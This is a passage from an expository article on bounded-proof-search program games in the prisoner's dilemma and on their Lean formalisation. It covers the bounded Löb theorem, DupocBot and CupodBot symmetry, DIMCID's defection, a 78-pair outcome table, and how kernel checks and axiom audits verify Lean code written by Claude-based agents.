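In September 2026, Levine posed a more general version of the question as an open problem for mathematicians. Suppose S has a proof of □P → P with k symbols, where □P means that S has a proof of P of any length. By Löb's theorem, S then also proves P. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of P can be, given k and the length of P. He would like a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for at least one standard proof system.

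Most of the added length in the nine-line proof of Löb's theorem seems to come from line 8, where S has to verify the proof of ψ that it has just completed. That proof is slightly longer than the k symbols we started with, so the total length is roughly k + E(k), plus terms that depend on the length of P. If E is a polynomial, the overhead is polynomial too, but finding actual numbers for a real system is harder.

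As a first case, Levine proposes finding an explicit k̂ for two copies of the bounded FairBot. He also suggests an experiment that needs no theory about large k. Someone could implement a limited proof search in a weak system, supply two explicit programs, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs of programs would show whether the smallest k seems to grow polynomially with program length.

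In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked for a more general tool, a version of the provability logic GL that keeps track of proof lengths for every box. Researchers could then extend the Haskell program that evaluates modal agents so that it also reports the limit each search needs. The current program assumes unlimited searches, so it can't predict how two agents will play with a limit of, say, a million characters.

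## What has been checked by machine

Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which depends on a formal system's ability to prove statements about its own proofs. Logicians had formalised most of this theory before researchers began using proof assistants for program games.

### Gödel and Löb in proof assistants

In 2005, Russell O'Connor published a Coq proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem states that any consistent system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. Lawrence Paulson later proved both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle. He used a theory of finite sets instead of Peano arithmetic because formulas and proofs are easier to code as sets than as numbers. The second theorem takes more work than the first because it needs the three facts about provability that lead to Löb's theorem.

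In 2016, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein formalised several versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, a proof assistant based on a type theory similar to Coq's. They defined small formal languages inside Agda as types of syntax trees and wrote functions that interpret each proof in these languages as an Agda proof. The languages therefore can't prove anything false unless Agda can too.

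The Lean library *Foundation* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2023) contains both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. It also contains arithmetical completeness theorems for provability logics, including GL, the logic used to work out matches between modal agents. The theorem for GL says that if GL can't prove a formula, we can replace its letters with sentences of arithmetic to get a sentence that PA can't prove.

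### Modal agents, then limited searches

Berns published a Lean library in 2026 that includes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, the library uses provability without any limit on proof length. It therefore has no measure of proof length and no evaluator that runs programs, so it can't be used to determine what two agents do when proofs are limited to a million characters.

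*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, covers nine programs whose proof searches are limited. They form 45 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. People proved all 45 outcomes in Lean by hand. An automated pipeline that turns plain-English descriptions of strategies into Lean theorems then reproved 40 of those outcomes without help.

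The ICML paper claims the first Lean 4 formalisation of proof-based program games. Duclaux and colleagues say theirs is, to their knowledge, the first formalisation of program games with limited resources. They don't cite the ICML paper, although the two papers overlap heavily, so it is unclear how the two claims relate. Most of what follows comes from Duclaux and colleagues' paper, which is much more explicit about the proof system.

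### A particular proof system

Critch and colleagues proved their theorems for any extension of PA that meets a list of conditions. To formalise the theorems, Duclaux and colleagues had to pick one system, which they call S. Its language is that of arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, which stand for the actions. Its axioms are those of PA together with

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0),

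and the same axiom with the two constants exchanged. The actions are therefore the numbers 0 and 1, but S leaves open which is which. In the standard reading, cooperation is 0 and defection is 1. A sentence has a proof in S only if it holds under both readings.

The exchanged axiom follows from the original in a few steps, and is included only to save those steps. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another proof that is no longer than the first, and this settles the match between DupocBot and CupodBot.

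A proof in S is a tree. Each node carries a finite set of formulas, which we read as "at least one of these holds", and the rules of logic connect each node to the ones above it. To find the length of a proof, we add up two things:

- **Nodes:** each node counts 1, plus the number of symbols in its formulas.
- **Examples:** whenever the proof shows that something exists by giving an example, the symbols of the example count too.

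A proof with no examples and two nodes, of 8 and 9 symbols, has length 9 + 10 = 19. A formula that stays in place through ten nodes counts ten times, so a limit of k allows less reasoning in S than k characters of ordinary text would.

The definition would fail if a proof's length didn't include the size of its examples. To prove "there is an x such that 0 = 0", you can give any number as the example, and the number then appears in none of the formulas. If its size didn't count, infinitely many proofs would have the same length, and a search up to that length would never end. Because it does count, only finitely many proofs have length at most k, and we can calculate a number B(k) greater than all their codes. The sentence □ₖφ then means "some number below B(k) codes a proof of φ that has length at most k".

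### Programs as data

In this formalisation, programs are members of an inductive type, like the small language of copiers used earlier to illustrate fuel. Following the notation of Duclaux and colleagues, we can write DupocBot like this:

```
def DupocBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k
    (.plays .opp .self Action.C)
    (.const Action.C)
    (.const Action.D)
```

The constructor `search` takes a limit, a statement to prove, and two programs, one to run if the search succeeds and one to run if it fails. The statement is also data. It can be about what one program plays against another, whether two programs have exactly the same code, or whether another statement has a proof of a given length, and it can combine such claims with "not" and "implies". Another constructor, `sim`, simulates a program.

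The evaluator is a relation between an amount of fuel, the two players, the program that is currently running, and an action. Fuel works as it did for the copiers. The clause for `search` depends on whether a proof of length at most k exists, and the user has to prove in Lean that one does or doesn't. Because the evaluator never runs the search, Duclaux and colleagues can establish the outcomes of matches that no computer could play.

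All the results depend on ten definitions. Three define the theory, the length of a proof and □ₖ. Others specify how numbers code programs and how sentences refer to programs and to other formulas. The rest turn a program's search into a sentence of S, determine a simulated program's opponent, and define the evaluator. Lean does not check whether these definitions are the intended ones. For example, if the definition of length left out some nodes, Lean would report no error, but programs would find proofs within limits that should be too small. To make the definitions easier to inspect, a separate file restates all ten for the ordinary natural numbers, and Lean's compiler checks that the restatements agree with the originals.

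### Showing that a short proof exists

Soundness is enough to show that some searches fail, such as DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

Showing that a search succeeds requires showing that a proof exists. Writing the proof out symbol by symbol would be tedious, so Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a theory proves every sentence that holds in all its models, meaning all structures in which its axioms are true. To apply the theorem to S, they check that the sentence holds in every model of PA under both readings of the constants.

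In the match between DupocBot(k) and CooperateBot, the sentence to prove under the standard reading is that CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k). Under the other reading, it is that DefectBot defects against CupodBot(k). Both are true for every k, so S has a single proof that covers all k. This proof has some fixed length N, and filling in a particular k adds only a little. DupocBot(k) therefore cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough. The completeness theorem gives no way to calculate N, so we can't work out from this argument how large k has to be.

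The proof for two copies of DupocBot uses the bounded Löb theorem, with a proved polynomial bound in place of the linear bound that Critch and colleagues assumed. If a sentence has a proof of length n, then S can prove in at most P(n) symbols that this proof exists, where P is a polynomial of degree 16. The proof also establishes that S can prove this general fact about itself.

The argument applies the n¹⁶ figure only to very short proofs, whose length grows like a power of lg k, the number of binary digits in k. Any power of lg k eventually falls far below k, but k may have to be very large first. Even if the proof had only lg k symbols and P(n) were exactly n¹⁶, P(n) would drop below k only when k passed about 3 × 10³².

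The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. Until it was finished, the theorem that two copies of DupocBot cooperate depended on the bound as an unproved assumption.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

If we swap C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, we get CupodBot's code. Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

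Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The result is another proof of the same length, for these reasons:

- The rules of logic treat the two constants alike.
- The axioms of PA contain neither constant, so they stay the same.
- The action axiom turns into its exchanged version, which is also an axiom.
- The length of a proof depends on how many symbols it has, not on which symbols they are.

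So a sentence has a proof of length at most k exactly when the exchanged sentence has one.

We want exchanging the actions in "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" to give "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". The obvious way of writing these sentences doesn't allow this, because S can refer to a program only through its code number, and a number contains neither action's constant. Suppose DupocBot(k) has code 900 and CupodBot(k) has code 1,000 (real codes would be vastly larger). Exchanging the constants would leave both numbers unchanged and give "CupodBot(k) defects against DupocBot(k)".

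Duclaux and colleagues therefore give programs names that contain the constants. They define a function reval(u, w, x), which takes the program with code x, replaces every action 0 with u and every action 1 with w, and returns the code of the result. Both names use the smaller of the two codes:

- DupocBot(k) has the name reval(c_C, c_D, 900).
- CupodBot(k) has the name reval(c_D, c_C, 900).

Under the standard reading, c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, so DupocBot's name leaves the program as it is and evaluates to 900. CupodBot's name exchanges the two actions and evaluates to 1,000. Exchanging the constants in either name gives the other name, symbol for symbol. CopyBot's code mentions neither action, so exchanging them doesn't change it, and its name doesn't need the constants.

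The rest of the proof is short:

1. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)".
2. Exchanging the constants in this sentence gives "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is the sentence that CupodBot(k) tries to prove. Both searches have the limit k, so either both succeed or both fail.
3. Suppose both succeed. Then CupodBot(k) defects, although S has proved that it cooperates. This is impossible because S is sound.
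4. Both searches therefore fail, and each program plays its default. DupocBot(k) defects and gets 3, while CupodBot(k) cooperates and gets −1.

No step requires a proof to fit within the limit, so the result holds even for tiny k. Both sentences that the programs try to prove are true, but neither has a proof of length k or less. The symmetry already rules out a short proof here, whereas in the match between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot we would need to know how long it takes to prove that a search failed.

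Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any program and its mirror image play opposite actions when they meet. CooperateBot and DefectBot are the simplest example. They claim the result about DupocBot and CupodBot only for S, which they designed to make the symmetry exact. In a system that fixed cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, exchanging the actions might make a proof slightly longer, so at some length limits one search might succeed while the other failed.

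### A program that can't help defecting

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and otherwise defects. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's *defection*, and otherwise cooperates. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Critch and colleagues gave an example in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. This seems right, because CooperateBot never defects.

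It is wrong once the limit is large. Let p mean "DIMCID(k) defects against this opponent" and q mean "this opponent defects against DIMCID(k)". DIMCID(k) looks for a proof that if p is false, then q is true, which is the same as "p or q".

1. Suppose S has a proof of p that is a little shorter than k.
2. If p is true, then so is "p or q". A few more symbols turn the proof of p into a proof of "p or q", which still fits within the limit.
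3. DIMCID(k) finds this proof and defects, so p is true.
4. S can carry out this reasoning for all k at once, so it proves "if p has a short enough proof, then p". By the bounded Löb theorem, p is true for all large k.

The argument never uses q, so DIMCID defects against every opponent if its limit is large enough. With a tiny limit, it finds no proof and cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

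DIMCID fails in the same way as the agent that took $5 instead of $10. It defects because it has proved the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, then CooperateBot defects". That statement is true only because DIMCID defects, which makes the premise false.

The correction also settles one of Critch and colleagues' open problems, the match between DupocBot and DIMCID. DIMCID defects for large k, so S can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and DupocBot defects too.

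CIMCIC's rule looks similar but is much safer. If CIMCIC finds its proof, it cooperates, which makes the premise of the proved implication true, so the opponent must cooperate too. Against DefectBot, the implication "if I cooperate, then DefectBot cooperates" is true only if CIMCIC defects, so CIMCIC is in effect searching for a proof of its own defection. If it found one, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. The search therefore fails, and CIMCIC defects. A proof of its own defection makes DIMCID defect but would make CIMCIC cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies to DIMCID's defection but not to CIMCIC's.

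### Seventy-eight pairs

Twelve programs form 78 pairs, again counting each program's match against itself. Duclaux and colleagues have proved the outcomes of 69 in Lean. The other nine outcomes depend on how long it takes S to prove that a search failed, and for these, Lean has checked the result in each possible case. The table gives the results for seven of the programs when k is large. The row program's action comes first, and a question mark indicates a conditional result.

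| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CupodTrollBot | CIMCIC | DIMDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | CC | CD | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| **DefectBot** | DC | DD | DD | DD | DC | DD | DD |
| **DupocBot** | CC | DD | CC | DC | ? | CC | ? |
| **CupodBot** | CC | DD | CD | DD | DD | ? | DD |
| **CupodTrollBot** | CC | CD | ? | DD | CC | ? | CC |
| **CIMCIC** | CC | DD | CC | ? | ? | CC | DC |
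| **DIMDID** | CC | DD | ? | DD | CC | CD | DD |

DIMDID defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. It is CIMCIC's mirror image, so when the two meet, DIMDID cooperates and CIMCIC defects. The symmetry also explains other entries. For example, two copies of CIMCIC cooperate, so two copies of DIMDID defect.

All nine conditional pairs include DupocBot or CIMCIC. These two cooperate only after they find a proof, so they have trouble when an opponent will cooperate but this is hard to prove. One such opponent, DBot, doesn't search for proofs. It runs its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot(k) would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that its own search of length k against DefectBot finds nothing.

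The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC was another open problem. Critch and colleagues had already ruled out the possibility that CupodBot defects while CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues connect each remaining outcome to what the programs can prove within the limit:

- If CIMCIC can prove that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC can't prove this, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
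- If neither can find its proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Either program can find its proof only if S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, for some n close to k. Whether S can do this is an open question. DupocBot's match with CupodTrollBot depends on the same question, so both results are conditional.

In 2022, Critch and colleagues weren't sure that existing logic was enough to build a limited-search version of every modal agent, and they asked for a bounded PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define one that has to prove both of PrudentBot's conditions in S within length k. For large k, it exploits CooperateBot, as it should. Against DupocBot, CIMCIC or its own copy, it has to prove that the other program's search against DefectBot fails. They cooperate if that proof fits within the limit and defect otherwise. The original PrudentBot cooperates with programs like itself,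 but we don't yet know whether the bounded version does.

### Who wrote the proofs, and what the kernel checked

The formalisation of S contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about two months, with changes recorded on 23 days. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code.

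A reader who doesn't trust someone else's build can check it with the Lean comparator. The tool replays the proofs through the kernel in an isolated environment, so a referee can verify the results without going through every proof. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) recommends it for checking the paper's roughly 3,700 lines of Lean, which its author produced with Claude.

Software can also check that nobody has added an assumption unnoticed. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a project whose build lists the axioms behind each of its 56 Lean declarations and fails if a list changes. The project is about the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky. It proves that declaring an intention to cooperate is never worse than the alternative if a verified mechanism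 handles the players' declarations. The proof relies on an outside assumption that a player's declaration faithfully reflects what they intend. The project states this assumption as an explicit condition and gives one example that meets it and one that doesn't. The failing example shows that the condition excludes something, unlike Li's definition of a system that avoids catastrophe.

Duclaux and colleagues run a similar census of axioms. Their build also checks that every pair of programs in their experiments has either a proved outcome or an explicit conditional one. These checks can't detect a definition with the wrong meaning, or bad data such as a wrong win rate in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*.

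Duclaux and colleagues calculate some of their results outside Lean. They take eight of the programs, use the proved outcomes as payoffs, and find the equilibria with a separate program that works in exact fractions. For the conditional pairs, they assume that the proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. Players may choose their programs at random, and in some of the equilibria everyone always cooperates. For example, each player can submit CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, the same as by cooperating. If CooperateBot were more likely, switching would give a higher average payoff. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of these eight programs, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

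Duclaux and colleagues then repeat the calculation assuming instead that DupocBot and DBot cooperate with each other, and write that the set of fully cooperative equilibria stays the same. I don't think this is right. DBot gets 3 by exploiting CooperateBot and now gets 2 from DupocBot, so against the same mixture it would average 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3, which is more than 2. So the mixture is no longer an equilibrium, although two players who both submit DupocBot still gain nothing by switching. The kernel had checked the outcomes used in this calculation, but not the claim that the set of equilibria stays the same.
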